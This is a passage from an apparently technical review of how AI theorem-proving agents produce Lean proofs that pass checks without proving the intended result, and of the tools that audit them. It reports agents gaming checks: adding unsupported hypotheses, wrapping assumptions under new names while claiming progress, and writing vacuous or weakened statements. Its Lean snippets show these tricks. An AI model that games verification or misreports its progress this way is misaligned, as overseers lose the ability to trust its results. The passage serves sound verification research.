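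Tree search still solves 1.8 times as many problems as whole-proof sampling at the smaller budget and 2.5 times as many at the larger one, although its lead shrinks from 14 problems to 7 and from 26 to 15. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which had no false proofs in the audit, also solved more problems with tree search, 26 instead of 18 at the smaller budget and 36 instead of 22 at the larger one. The PutnamBench figures come from single runs, so a difference of one or two problems doesn't mean much, but these gaps are larger.

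Tree search also produced more false proofs than whole-proof sampling, 11 against 4 at the smaller budget and 19 against 8 at the larger. But it found more proofs of every kind, and at the larger budget false proofs made up about the same share of the total for tree search (43%) as for whole-proof sampling (44%). Tree search could still encourage false proofs, because a step that leads to one the server accepts gets a better score, and the search then sends more attempts in that direction. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the counts to the search procedure. They suggest only that it could multiply false proofs from a model that already writes them.

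They say they are not experts in Lean and that their audit's screening signs cannot rule out undocumented tricks, so they call the removed proofs "potential exploits". Running `#print axioms` on everything partly makes up for these limits, but it doesn't test whether a formal statement means what the original problem meant.

The one false proof that the paper prints in full shows how ordinary such proofs can look. The problem, from the 1997 competition, is to prove that a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below, leaves the same remainder when divided by n as a tower of n − 1 twos. The proof is laid out as an induction. In the inductive step, the model wrote a series of tactics to try in turn, with `apply?` near the end. When the earlier ones left the goal open, `apply?` closed it with a placeholder. The rest of the proof then used the inductive step as if it had been proved.

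### Why the server let these proofs through

The Kimina server flagged a similar proof in May 2025 but apparently passed dozens like it in 2026. Vamshi and Yang attribute this to the fault that DeepSeek's model had exploited, which they say is still present in Lean 4.15.0, the version they used.

That explanation doesn't fit the evidence. The old fault kept the theorem out of Lean's output, so Lean had no theorem to list axioms for. In the printed example from 2026, `#print axioms` found the theorem and listed four axioms, including `sorryAx`. Morrison had also run a minimal version of the old fault on Lean 4.15.0 for the thread that Zhu started, and Lean added the theorem and printed the usual warning that it used `sorry`.

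The more likely cause is the script that read the server's results. According to Dos Santos and colleagues, the server returns Lean's messages, and a separate client package can turn them into a verdict. Vamshi and Yang say their check scans the source for the token `sorry`. A proof that gets its placeholder from `apply?` doesn't contain that token, so the scan would pass it even if Lean had printed a warning. The 2025 check evidently took the warning into account. The paper doesn't specify exactly what code produced the verdicts, so this explanation is an inference.

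If this explanation is right, the audit measures what a text search misses when Lean is working as intended. That would be worse for people who write checking scripts than a leftover bug, because upgrading Lean would not help. People also keep finding new ways for a placeholder to get into a proof. In February 2026, Wieser reported in *optConfig causes tactics to be ignored* that a customised tactic could make Lean skip part of a proof and insert a placeholder, with a warning but no error.

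### Why a model can be clean on one benchmark and not another

*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, audited 635 miniF2F proofs that developers had already published, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. Its check of axiom footprints found no `sorry` placeholders in any of them. The tool also looks for banned tactics, searches for counterexamples, and scores how closely each formal statement matches the original problem.

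All 438 DeepSeek proofs also passed a stricter test that doesn't allow proofs to rely on Lean's compiler. Eleven of the Kimina proofs failed it because they used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. SafeVerify's developer, GasStationManager (2025), had already reported 11 such proofs in Kimina's release in *A more robust RL pipeline?*. The one they examined more closely used the tactic to count the members of a small set, which seems harmless. These proofs differ from placeholders because the computer did carry out the calculation.

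DeepSeek's original release had 439 miniF2F proofs, and DeepSeek later removed the false one, leaving 438. Yang and colleagues therefore almost certainly checked the corrected files. Their audit confirms that the corrected release is clean, but it can't show how often the model writes false proofs.

Vamshi and Yang could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2 in this way because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's own statements, with `sorry` still in place of each proof. Nobody can check the developers' miniF2F score from those files, but this doesn't mean the model failed to prove the statements. When Vamshi and Yang ran the 8-billion-parameter version themselves, none of the accepted proofs depended on `sorryAx`.

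A clean footprint also doesn't mean that the formal statements have been checked. ProofGate's automatic scoring marked 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F-test items as misaligned, meaning that the formal statement seemed not to match the problem in words. Yang and colleagues note that this is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from earlier expert annotation. The agreement is encouraging, but two methods can give similar totals while flagging different problems, so the figure is more reliable as an estimate for the whole set than as a judgment of any one theorem.

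Vamshi and Yang's audit, which used newly written proofs, also found no placeholders in the accepted miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek's small model, though it found many in the same model's PutnamBench proofs. The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the difference. On miniF2F, the small model solved about three quarters of the test problems by whole-proof sampling, so it usually finds a valid proof before it produces a false one. And when `apply?` is a last resort, as in the tower proof, it never runs if an earlier tactic closes the goal, so a miniF2F proof can contain `apply?` and still be sound. On PutnamBench, whole-proof sampling found no valid proof for more than 98% of the problems, and the model made 32 or 128 attempts at each, any of which could produce a false proof.

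Difficulty alone can't explain the false passes, because the physics benchmarks are also hard and had none. On one of them, suspicious patterns appeared in attempts at only 1 of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang think the model didn't know the physics definitions well enough. A placeholder can close a goal, but the rest of the proof still has to compile. DeepSeek's model could write a convincing enough induction around a gap in a Putnam problem, but apparently couldn't do the same with quantum field theory.

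## Missing steps moved into axioms, hypotheses and wrapper lemmas

A proof can lack a step even when neither the agent nor a tactic has inserted a placeholder. The agent only has to assume the step somewhere its harness doesn't check. The earlier example about consecutive numbers shows how. Below, `Step` is the unproved fact, `Target` is the theorem we want, and `target_of_step` is the finished part of the argument.

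```lean
def Step : Prop := ∀ n : Nat, ∃ k, n * (n + 1) = 2 * k
def Target : Prop := ∀ m n : Nat, m = n + 1 → ∃ k, n * m = 2 * k

theorem target_of_step (s : Step) : Target := by
  intro m n h
  rw [h]
  exact s n
```

An agent that can't prove `Step` can declare it as an axiom:

```lean
axiom step : Step
theorem main₁ : Target := target_of_step step
```

It can make `Step` a hypothesis of the main theorem, as in the earlier conditional version of `consecutive_even`:

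```lean
theorem main₂ (s : Step) : Target :=
  target_of_step s
```

It can put `Step` in a structure, which is Lean's way of grouping data and conditions under one name. (A type class does the same, except that Lean looks for a suitable bundle automatically.)

```lean
structure Setup : Prop where step : Step
theorem main₃ (S : Setup) : Target := target_of_step S.step
```

Or it can "reduce" `Step` to a supposedly deeper fact, which is `Step` under another name:

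```lean
def ParityBridge : Prop := Step
theorem step_of_bridge (h : ParityBridge) : Step := h
```

It can then reduce `ParityBridge` to something else in the same way, for as long as anyone lets it.

All of this code builds without a warning. The table lists which checks find the gap. A theorem's signature here means its hypotheses and conclusion.

| Where the step went | Placeholder count | Axiom footprint | Reading the signature |
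|---|---|---|---|
| Custom axiom | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Hypothesis | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Field of a structure or type class | Missed | Missed | Found only by reading the definition of the structure too |
| Chain of renamed assumptions | Missed | Missed | Found only by unfolding the new names |

### Custom axioms

Custom axioms are the easiest of these to catch, because `#print axioms` lists them by name. In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, Miller (2026), a mathematician, directed Claude models for about a month as they formalized Dobrushin's 1979 derivation in Lean. The Vlasov equation describes a large cloud of particles by a single density, and Dobrushin derived it from Newton's laws by letting the number of particles grow. Miller treated the work as a game with a fixed win condition. The code had to compile with no `sorry` in anything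 the target theorems depended on, and `#print axioms` had to return exactly the three standard axioms for each target.

Miller describes a custom axiom as "a sorry renamed to look principled", and notes that the developers of autonomous provers have reported such renamed gaps in their own systems. (Read literally, "exactly" would also disqualify a theorem that needs only two of the three axioms, which can't be the intention.)

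The project's other rules are based on trusting only the machine's output. Miller reran `#print axioms` after every structural change and never accepted an agent's report of success instead. The rules also require a successful build before any other check, because a check run after a failed build may read cached files and certify the old version.

A similar rule appears in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), where agents prove in Lean that programs written in Rust do what they should. An agent may only fill in the proof. The statement must stay identical to the original, byte for byte, and Lean must report no axioms beyond the standard three, which also rules out `native_decide`. An agent that believes a theorem is false can hand it back with a reason, and a theorem that nobody manages to prove stays open with notes for the next attempt. Both options give the agent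 something honest to do when it is stuck. (Comparator, the tool Buzzard used on Fermat's Last Theorem, likewise works from a list of permitted axioms.)

Any such list protects a project only if the agents can't change it. In Lu and colleagues' quantum complexity project, agents could propose edits to the checks and review instructions as well as to proofs. The review system therefore loaded its instructions from a protected branch, so an agent's edit to those instructions did not affect the review of that edit.

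### Hypothesis creep

An agent that knows about the axiom check can still assume a missing step by adding it as a hypothesis. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, Ilin (2026) calls this "hypothesis creep" and considers it the most persistent fault of Claude Code, which wrote all the Lean in the project. The project formalized a theorem that, in the steady states of a charged plasma, the particles have the same bell-shaped distribution of velocities everywhere, the electric field is zero, and the magnetic field is constant.

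On 3 March 2026 the number of placeholders fell from 25 to 7, partly through real proofs from an automated prover called Aristotle. By the next day the main theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which should have been lemmas. Ilin had already complained to the agent about "adding hypotheses that are actually lemmas to be proven", but the complaint did not stop it. The project's instruction file eventually included the line "The goal is not to end up with 0 sorry's!" It ranked a `sorry` above an unnecessary hypothesis, because a `sorry` is visible to everyone and leaves the theorem's statement unchanged.

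The finished theorem has 12 hypotheses: two positive constants, the positivity, smoothness and decay of the solution, a bound on how steeply it varies, and the four equations of the physical system. The steepness bound is a real restriction that doesn't follow from the others, so it stays. Another growth condition follows from that bound and smoothness, so the agent proved it instead of assuming it. A separate theorem shows that all 12 hypotheses can hold at once.

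Ilin could make this reduction because somebody who understood the plasma argument was reading the statement. The project took about 50 hours of supervision over ten days, and Ilin thinks the supervisor has to know the proof well enough to notice when the agent weakens the theorem. Counting hypotheses can help with this but isn't enough by itself, because a sound theorem may need twelve hypotheses, and a theorem with only one may simply assume its conclusion.

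### When a conditional theorem is legitimate

Mathematicians often prove theorems under assumptions. Cryptographers, for example, prove schemes secure assuming that some computational problem is hard. A conditional theorem is legitimate when its assumption has a recognisable name and a known status (proved elsewhere or an open conjecture), and whoever announces the theorem discloses the assumption. Miller gives an example from quantum field theory. The first release of a Lean formalisation by Douglas, Hoback, Mei and Nissim assumed three classical results, including Minlos's theorem. They disclosed all three, and the gaps have since been closed.

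Conditional lemmas are also useful inside a project. In one change that Lu and colleagues describe, review agents noticed that an intermediate theorem assumed variance bounds that the original paper does not. The repair kept the partial argument as a conditional helper, restored the paper's statement, and recorded the missing bounds as a task, which a later session completed by proving them. The helper would have inflated the project's progress if it had kept the theorem's name and its status as complete.

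A false assumption can make a theorem useless even when it is stated openly. Part of the same project assumed that a certain matrix Z was at least as large as the identity, which is false even in one dimension, where Z can be 1/2. Deductions from this assumption could be valid, but the assumption could never be proved, so the agents had to find an argument that avoided it. When agents turn a difficult lemma into a hypothesis, they also lose the chance to discover that it is false. Aristotle disproved 28 of the 220 lemmas that Ilin's agents sent to it.

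Miller's own project has a conditional theorem near the top, the mean-field limit, in which N particles obeying Newton's laws approach the Vlasov solution as N grows. The main ingredient is Dobrushin's stability estimate, which bounds how fast two solutions can drift apart. The project proves that estimate, but the Lean theorem takes it as a hypothesis.

Citing the stability theorem is not quite enough to connect it to the mean-field theorem. As printed in the paper, the stability theorem provides some constant for each pair of solutions, while the mean-field theorem needs one constant that works for every N. Miller explains that the proof produces such a constant, and that each particle system is a solution of the required kind. This is convincing mathematically, but the Lean theorem does not include the connection, so readers must make it themselves. Miller discloses the assumption beside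 the theorem and prints the Lean statement in an appendix, so the result is legitimate. The abstract slightly overstates the result by listing the mean-field limit among the things completely formalised.

One of the project's written lessons also relies too heavily on the footprint. It tells agents to use `#print axioms` to certify that a reorganisation of the code has preserved the meaning of its hypotheses. The command can show that the reorganisation introduced no new axiom, but the footprint would not change if the reorganisation turned `main₂` into `main₃` or gave `main₂` another hypothesis.

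### Fields of structures and type classes

A long list of hypotheses in a theorem's signature looks suspicious. An agent can shorten the signature by putting the hypotheses in a structure, but the theorem still depends on all of them.

Ilin's project shows both the risk and the proper use of such assumptions. To reduce the number of hypotheses from 42 to 12, the agent bundled 15 scattered ones into a structure called `VelocityDecayConditions`. It also wrote a type class, `FlatTorus3`, whose 22 fields listed the facts about three-dimensional periodic space that the proof needed. By 7 March, the abstract theorem, which assumed such conditions, had no placeholders.

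The agents then had to prove that the actual objects satisfied the conditions. For the torus, they proved all 22 fields. For the Coulomb force between charged particles, they had to prove 17 conditions on the collision operator, which blows up when two particles have the same velocity. This added 35 placeholders in a day and needed about 4,000 lines of estimates. Ilin calls it the hardest part of the formalisation. The agents closed the last placeholder on the night of 9 March. The placeholder count had also been zero two days earlier, before they had proved any of this hardest part.

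On 9 April 2026, an early draft in Lu and colleagues' project assumed the intermediate steps of an important theorem as fields of a structure called `SelfImprovementBridgePackage`. The theorem's proof discarded one of the hypotheses that the original paper uses, then took the conclusion from a field named `finalFields`. Later proofs could not supply the package. One field required a symmetry that their objects didn't have, and another gave bounds on a single-point space when the argument needed them on a much larger space. The agents eventually restored the theorem's signature, removed the wrappers, and proved the steps.

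Lu and colleagues later added two automatic scanners, one for names that suggest an assumed step and one for hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion. When they ran the finished name scanner on old versions of the code, it flagged 63 declarations in the 6 May version and none in those from 11 May, the day it went into use, to 5 June. The lack of flags is weak evidence on its own, because an agent can pass a name check by choosing a different name. Reviewers also continued to examine the definitions.

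### Accounting for every hypothesis

A stricter approach is to require a reason for each assumption. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, while formalising results from van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*. Textbook statistics has many regularity conditions, so an extra one is hard to spot. Wei and colleagues call an unsupported assumption in a theorem's signature "hypothesis laundering", and one added to a definition "definition drift".

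An agent called the Auditor keeps a table with a row for every hypothesis of a main theorem, including the type-class arguments, and for every field of the project's own definitions. Each row gets one of four labels:

- *High-confidence* means that the book states the assumption, and the row must quote it with a page number.
- *Implied* means that the book's wording presupposes it. A limit distribution that "has covariance matrix Σ", for example, must have finite second moments.
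- *Lean-artifact* means that Lean needs the condition to express the same mathematics. The agent has to name the specific need, and can't just write "implicit in book".
- *Potential-drift* means that nothing in the book supports it. The system tries to remove the assumption or find another proof, and asks the human user only if there is evidence that the theorem needs it.

The rules allow some assumptions that a reader would reject after a quick comparison with the book. For example, the Lean version of the theorem on the local asymptotic minimax bound, which limits how well any estimator can perform, has two conditions that the textbook's theorem doesn't list. The textbook states at the start of its proof that it covers only the case where both conditions hold. The Lean theorem therefore proves the same result as the book's proof, which is narrower than the theorem the book states.

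While working on the same bound, the agents took a bad shortcut and added four unsupported assumptions to make it work. One required the loss function to grow without limit. The book requires only a "bowl-shaped" loss, and its definition allows a loss that is always zero. The code had no placeholders and a clean footprint, but it covered fewer cases than the book. The Auditor flagged the four assumptions, and the agents found a proof that didn't need them.

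Another theorem's signature included two unsupported conditions as hypotheses. After the Auditor rejected them, a later version made them fields of two structure definitions, one for differentiability and one for the set of directions in which the model can vary. This emptied the theorem's list of suspicious hypotheses, while the build still passed and `#print axioms` still printed the same three names. The Auditor then compared the definitions with the book, found no basis for the new fields, and put both conditions back on the list. The agents eventually rebuilt the proof around a construction from one of the book's examples, which removed the need for either condition.

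To catch such changes, the project stores a snapshot of each main theorem's full signature as Lean elaborates it, along with the bodies of the project's own definitions that the signature uses. A script regenerates the snapshot and fails if anything differs. It also rejects a commit that updates the snapshot without updating the table of reasons. Expanding every detail would have produced around 100,000 lines, so the snapshot leaves some notation folded, which keeps it under 1,000 lines and readable by a person. The script can still miss one kind of change, in which Lean swaps one internal type-class instance for another that prints identically.

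A snapshot only detects changes, so somebody has to check the first version against the book. The coupling rule requires an update to the table but doesn't test whether the new reason is good. Wei and colleagues finished with about 80,700 lines of Lean and no potential-drift rows on the five theorems they highlight. In the two cases they describe in detail, the audit caught problems that a build and an axiom check had missed, but two successes don't show how often the Auditor misses something. The Auditor ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, as the agents it was checking.

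### Empty wrapping and Trellis

Repeatedly renaming an assumption distorts the record of progress most, because each version looks like a new result. Pegden (2026), in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, describes an experiment in which a file for one target theorem grew to thousands of lines, with essentially every lemma deriving its conclusion from an unproved hypothesis. Over about 150 cycles, the agent kept renaming and repackaging that hypothesis. Each time it told the reviewing agent that it had reduced the problem to something else, but the set of open assumptions never got smaller. Pegden calls this "empty wrapping".

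Trellis, Pegden's answer to this, starts from the working definition that a proof is rigorous if any step can routinely be spelled out in as much detail as anyone wants. An agent that can't yet prove a step in Lean should therefore be able to break it into more detailed steps, and Trellis tries to make that the only alternative to proving the step.

The system represents a proof as a graph of nodes. Each node holds one definition or theorem, written once in ordinary mathematical prose and once in Lean. Agents acting as judges apply three tests:

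- **Substantiveness:** the prose states something that the original paper really uses, and it isn't essentially a copy of another node.
- **Correspondence:** the Lean statement means the same as the prose statement.
- **Soundness:** the prose proof is detailed enough to check line by line, and everything it relies on is in Mathlib or in the nodes it cites.

In the first phase, the agents write statements until all the nodes pass. Trellis then works out which definitions can affect the meaning of the target theorems, and a person approves those definitions and the targets. Agents can't change any of them afterwards without going back for human approval. In the second phase, a worker agent proves nodes in Lean or adds more detailed nodes beneath them, and the judges must approve the additions.

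An ordinary program, which Pegden calls the kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel), enforces these rules. It stores each verdict with a fingerprint of the text the judge approved, and reopens most verdicts if a relevant statement changes. It also sends every submitted edit to a separate checker, which compiles the edit where the worker can't tamper with the build and rejects unapproved axioms. The worker can run the same checker while drafting, so it doesn't waste a cycle on differences between two setups.

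Pegden tested Trellis on a new paper by Domagoj Bradač, which improved a lower bound on Ramsey numbers that had stood for half a century. The Ramsey number r(s, k) is the smallest n for which every graph with n vertices contains either s vertices that are all connected to each other or k vertices with no connections between them. Trellis had to formalise five theorems from the paper, with GPT-5.5 in every role.

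The run took 140 cycles over about two days and used 35% of the weekly allowance of a ChatGPT Pro subscription. It finished on 30 May 2026, three days after the paper appeared. The final graph has 156 nodes and 12,854 lines of Lean. All 119 theorems and lemmas passed the separate checker, with no `sorryAx` or other nonstandard axioms. The second phase started with only 20 theorems and lemmas, so most of the growth came from breaking steps down. The prose proofs grew to 15,196 words, about four times the length of the main part of Bradač's paper.

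### Can a language model judge substance?

The weak point is that a language model decides whether a new node is substantial, and the other two tests give little protection against a well-written wrapper. If a lemma assumes the missing step, it still compiles, so Trellis treats it as proved and waives the soundness test. The lemma also passes the correspondence test if its prose states the same assumption. Catching it then depends on the substantiveness judge, which in this run was the same model as the worker. Lu and colleagues warn that automated reviewers can share the proving agents' bias towards code that merely compiles.

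During the second phase of the Ramsey run, the substantiveness judge approved 113 of the 117 nodes it reviewed. This might mean that the worker had learned to propose sensible steps, or that the judge was lenient.

Pegden replies that the judges affect only whether a run makes progress. A person has approved the target statements, and the checker compiles the proofs without relying on any agent's judgment. Even if the judges approve a hundred empty wrappers, the worker still has to prove the original target without adding a hypothesis to it. In the Ramsey run, the person had to approve only the five target theorems and four definitions, because no other node could change what the targets mean. Empty wrappers therefore can't lead to a false claim of completion, provided that the person read those nine statements correctly and the supervising software works as designed.

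I find no good reason to doubt that part of the reply.

It is still unclear whether the judges prevent wasted work, which was the problem Trellis set out to solve. The kernel has a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the judges' opinion. It treats the nodes that exist at the start of the second phase as milestones and counts how many have complete Lean proofs, including proofs of all the helper nodes added beneath them. Breaking steps down never creates new milestones, so wrappers can't raise this count. If the count stalls for too long, the kernel calls another agent to study the problem and advise the reviewer. In the Ramsey run, the count stalled from cycle 80 to cycle 101, triggered this kind of audit, and then rose to all 20 milestones.

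The run is good evidence that the whole system can finish a real research paper, but weaker evidence about the value of the substantiveness test. Pegden doesn't report running the simpler pipeline on Bradač's paper, or Trellis with that test switched off, so GPT-5.5 may have needed less checking than Trellis was designed to provide. During Trellis's other Ramsey formalisation, a two-week run on a paper about r(3, k), the software changed so much that the nearly complete result was no longer compatible with the newer version, and a person had to direct another agent, Codex, to finish it.

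## Goals that close because the statement says nothing

Some formal statements are vacuous, either because they hold regardless of the mathematics they are meant to express or because their hypotheses can never all be true. An agent can prove such a statement without learning anything about the problem, whereas a theorem that assumes a missing step at least shows that the step implies the result. The placeholder count, the kernel and the axiom footprint do not detect vacuous statements.

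### Five empty theorems

Suppose an agent has to prove that n(n + 1) is always even, and writes one of these:

```lean
theorem even₁ (n : Nat) : True := trivial

theorem even₂ (n : Nat) : ∃ k : Nat, k = k := ⟨0, rfl⟩

theorem even₃ (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : 5 < n) :
    ∃ k, n * (n + 1) = 2 * k := by
  exfalso
  omega

def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := True
theorem even₄ (n : Nat) : IsEven (n * (n + 1)) := trivial

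theorem even₅ (n : Nat) (h : ∃ k, n * (n + 1) = 2 * k) :
    ∃ k, n * (n + 1) = 2 * k := h
```

The first statement replaces the claim with `True`, which Lean can always prove. The second requires only a number k that equals itself, so 0 works, as would any other number. The third has contradictory hypotheses, since no n is both below 5 and above 5. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same two lines would also prove that n(n + 1) is odd.

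`even₄` is the hardest to spot because its statement reads correctly, and a reader has to look up `IsEven` to find that it is true of every number. `#print axioms` also searches the definitions that a statement uses, so it would have listed `sorryAx` if the body of `IsEven` had been `sorry`, but the body is `True`, which leaves it nothing to list. The last theorem is the extreme case of a conditional theorem because it assumes its own conclusion.

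Vacuous statements are easy to spot in a five-line file but can be hard to spot in a large project. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn most of a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. They list vacuous formalisation among the three main kinds of failure that needed a human expert. Typically, a definition drifted until it admitted objects that the book never intended, and later lemmas about it became trivial to prove. The experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

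Program verification has the same weak spots. The hypotheses are preconditions, which limit the inputs a program may receive, and the conclusion is a specification of the output. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be sorted, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. If no input meets the precondition, any program passes.

### How often models write them

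*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked six AI systems to write Lean statements, without proofs, for all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*, a standard graduate textbook. Five systems got one attempt at each exercise. The sixth, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on GPT-5, retried with Lean's error messages until its code compiled or its budget ran out.

They then checked the output of the five single-attempt systems for eleven suspicious patterns, mostly with text searches. The table shows how many times each pattern occurred.

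| Pattern | GPT-5 | Gemma4-31B | Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: the conclusion is `True` | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 85 |
| C2: the answer is a free parameter, as in "M is in B if and only if `answer`" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C3: filler text such as `some_condition` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C4: a hypothesis is `True` | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C5: the conclusion is `True` and the proof is finished | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
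| C6: a definition's body is `True` | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C7: an existential puts no condition on its witness | 54 | 6 | 66 | 27 | 2 |
| C8: the conclusion is "P or not P" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C9: a definition's body is `sorry` | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C10 and C11: `sorry` inside the statement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Declarations searched | 4,679 | 3,858 | 2,334 | 3,340 | 2,009 |
| Share with at least one pattern | 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 4.6% |

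DeepSeek's model tends to replace the theorem's conclusion with `True`, and it often supplies the proof as well, so the file doesn't produce a `sorry` warning. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained specifically to write Lean statements, mostly keeps the existence claim but drops the condition that the object must satisfy. C4 is slightly different from the rest of the list because replacing a hypothesis with `True` removes a restriction. This makes the theorem stronger, so the result is more likely to be false than empty.

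These low rates are lower bounds, because none of the patterns covers contradictory hypotheses or an assumed conclusion. Both would be hard to find with a text search.

Lee and colleagues therefore also had Claude Opus 4.7 compare every file with its exercise. It classified as vacuous 1.3% of Gemma's files, 2.2% of GPT-5's, 2.3% of Qwen's, 5.3% of Goedel's and 20.2% of DeepSeek's. These are percentages of files, while those in the table are percentages of declarations, and a file may have several declarations. They did not calibrate the judge against experts, and they treat its scores as a way to compare systems.

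The figure for Codex interests me most because agents that prove theorems work in the same kind of loop. The judge called 4.6% of Codex's files vacuous, about twice the rate for a single attempt by GPT-5, the same underlying model. Codex also had 338 files with a conclusion that was too weak, against 189 for GPT-5, though it had only 10% more files in total. But the loop also raised the share of exercises with at least one compiling declaration from 44.1% to 95.5%, and the share of files judged faithful from 45.1% to 51.2%.

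Some of the extra vacuous files may come from exercises for which GPT-5 had produced nothing, which were probably harder. But a loop that stops when the code compiles also accepts any change that makes it compile, including a weaker statement. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates competition problems into Lean. The system does not rely on compiler errors alone because, according to the paper, the resulting repairs often drop hypotheses or make them trivial.

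### Planting an error and looking for a proof

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test translations that depends less on a judge's opinion. A faithful formal version of a false claim is also false, so it can't be proved. If someone makes a claim false by planting an error in it and the formal version can still be proved, the translation has changed the claim or made it vacuous.

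They started with 1,179 solutions to mathematical problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad level, that human experts had marked as free of errors. They split these into 12,784 steps, each accompanied by the earlier steps it relies on, and then did the following:

1. GPT-5.2 made a small change to each step so that it became false.
2. The system under test translated both the original and the altered step into Lean.
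3. A prover, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, tried to prove each formal statement and also its negation.

A faithful system should produce a provable statement from the original step and a refutable one from the altered step. Cornish and colleagues count three kinds of failure. The false negative rate is the share of original steps whose translation the prover refutes. The false positive rate is the share of altered steps whose translation it proves. The formalisation failure rate is the share of all inputs, original and altered, that produced no valid Lean. Together they give a lower bound on unfaithfulness:

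lower bound = ½ × false negative rate + ½ × false positive rate + formalisation failure rate

The figure is a lower bound because a weak prover can only miss failures. The bound assumes that the altered steps are false. Three language models judged 97.8% of them false, human annotators agreed with one of those models on 95.9% of a sample of 219, and removing the doubtful cases changed no main figure by more than 0.01. The bound also assumes that the prover's proofs are sound. The prover is the same small model that used `apply?` to pass PutnamBench problems, so the proof checker has to check for placeholders. These steps are much easier than Putnam problems, so I doubt that many false proofs were accepted.

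Among four models trained to write Lean statements, Goedel had the lowest false negative rate overall, meaning that its translations of true steps were the most often provable. On the three hardest of the four problem sets, it also had the highest false positive rate, meaning that its translations of false steps were the most often provable. When Cornish and colleagues planted the errors with a simple script instead of GPT-5.2, a further 9 to 11 percent of Goedel's altered steps on those three sets moved from refuted to proved.

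The study also covered four general-purpose models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7), which all had lower false positive rates than the specialised ones. Claude and Gemini also beat Goedel on the combined measure for every problem set. However, their prompt included instructions not to correct mistakes and examples of false statements translated faithfully, which may explain part of the difference.

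A proof of an altered step doesn't always mean that the statement is empty. One system, StepFun, received the false claim that 2 × 54 = 118 and wrote a theorem with the correct value, 108, which is a perfectly good theorem about something else. The false positive rate mixes such silent corrections with vacuous statements, and Cornish and colleagues don't separate the two. Their examples include several of the vacuous kind:

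| Altered step | System | What the system wrote | Why it has a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A segment has length 12 (the correct value is 13) | GPT-5.2 | 12 = 12 | The points and the distance formula are gone |
| Change equals the amount paid plus the total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | The same equation, with itself as a hypothesis | The conclusion is assumed |
| 1000 − 2 = 686 | Kimina | The same equation, with invented hypotheses about two rates | The hypotheses contradict each other |
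| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | Kimina | The same claim, with x a natural number | No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus | The same equation, with n a natural number | Natural-number division rounds both sides down to 0 |

The fourth example is the most worrying because the statement became vacuous only when the claim was false. When Kimina translated the correct version of that step, with 45 in place of 51, it made x a real number, as it should. Someone who had checked the system on correct mathematics would have seen nothing wrong.

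### Trivial tactics and a swapped goal

The simplest test for a finished project, where an auditor can't plant errors in every statement, is to see whether Lean can close each goal with almost no reasoning. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, include this test in the checks for their Lean version of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), an online reference run by the US standards institute NIST. They try tactics such as `rfl`, which works when two sides are equal by definition, and `simp`, which applies the library's simplification rules. If one succeeds, the statement goes back for review. With `trivial` and `assumption` added, these tactics would close all the examples at the start of this section except `even₃`, which needs an arithmetic solver.

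Sound statements can also be easy to prove, so this test raises some false alarms. Mei and Douglas ran it on two outside collections that contain no proofs, where it was the only vacuity test they could use. It flagged 27 of 718 statements. Expert review found that 13 of the 27 were false alarms, about 3% of the statements that the collections label correct. On a third collection, taken from research projects, 8 of 12 flags were false alarms. The test therefore rarely flags a sound statement, but about half of its flags are wrong. It would do much worse on the helper lemmas of a large project, many of which should be provable with a single `simp`, so it is better suited to target theorems.

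Mei and Douglas's second test looks for contradictory hypotheses. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a proposition that Lean can't unfold and knows nothing about, keeps the old proof, and compiles the file again. Here is `even₃` after the swap:

```lean
opaque VacQ : Prop

theorem even₃_test (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : 5 < n) : VacQ := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

This still compiles, so the proof doesn't depend on the original conclusion. The other four proofs fail after the swap because each one depends on its conclusion, even though that conclusion is empty.

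The swap tests a proof, so it can't run on an unproved statement. It also misses contradictory hypotheses if the agent's proof didn't use the contradiction. And it can flag a good theorem that is meant to show its hypotheses conflict. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, can be stated with the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ as a hypothesis and `False` as the conclusion. Establishing that hypotheses are consistent requires exhibiting an object that satisfies them all, as Ilin's plasma project did for its 12 hypotheses.

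### The zeros of a Fresnel integral

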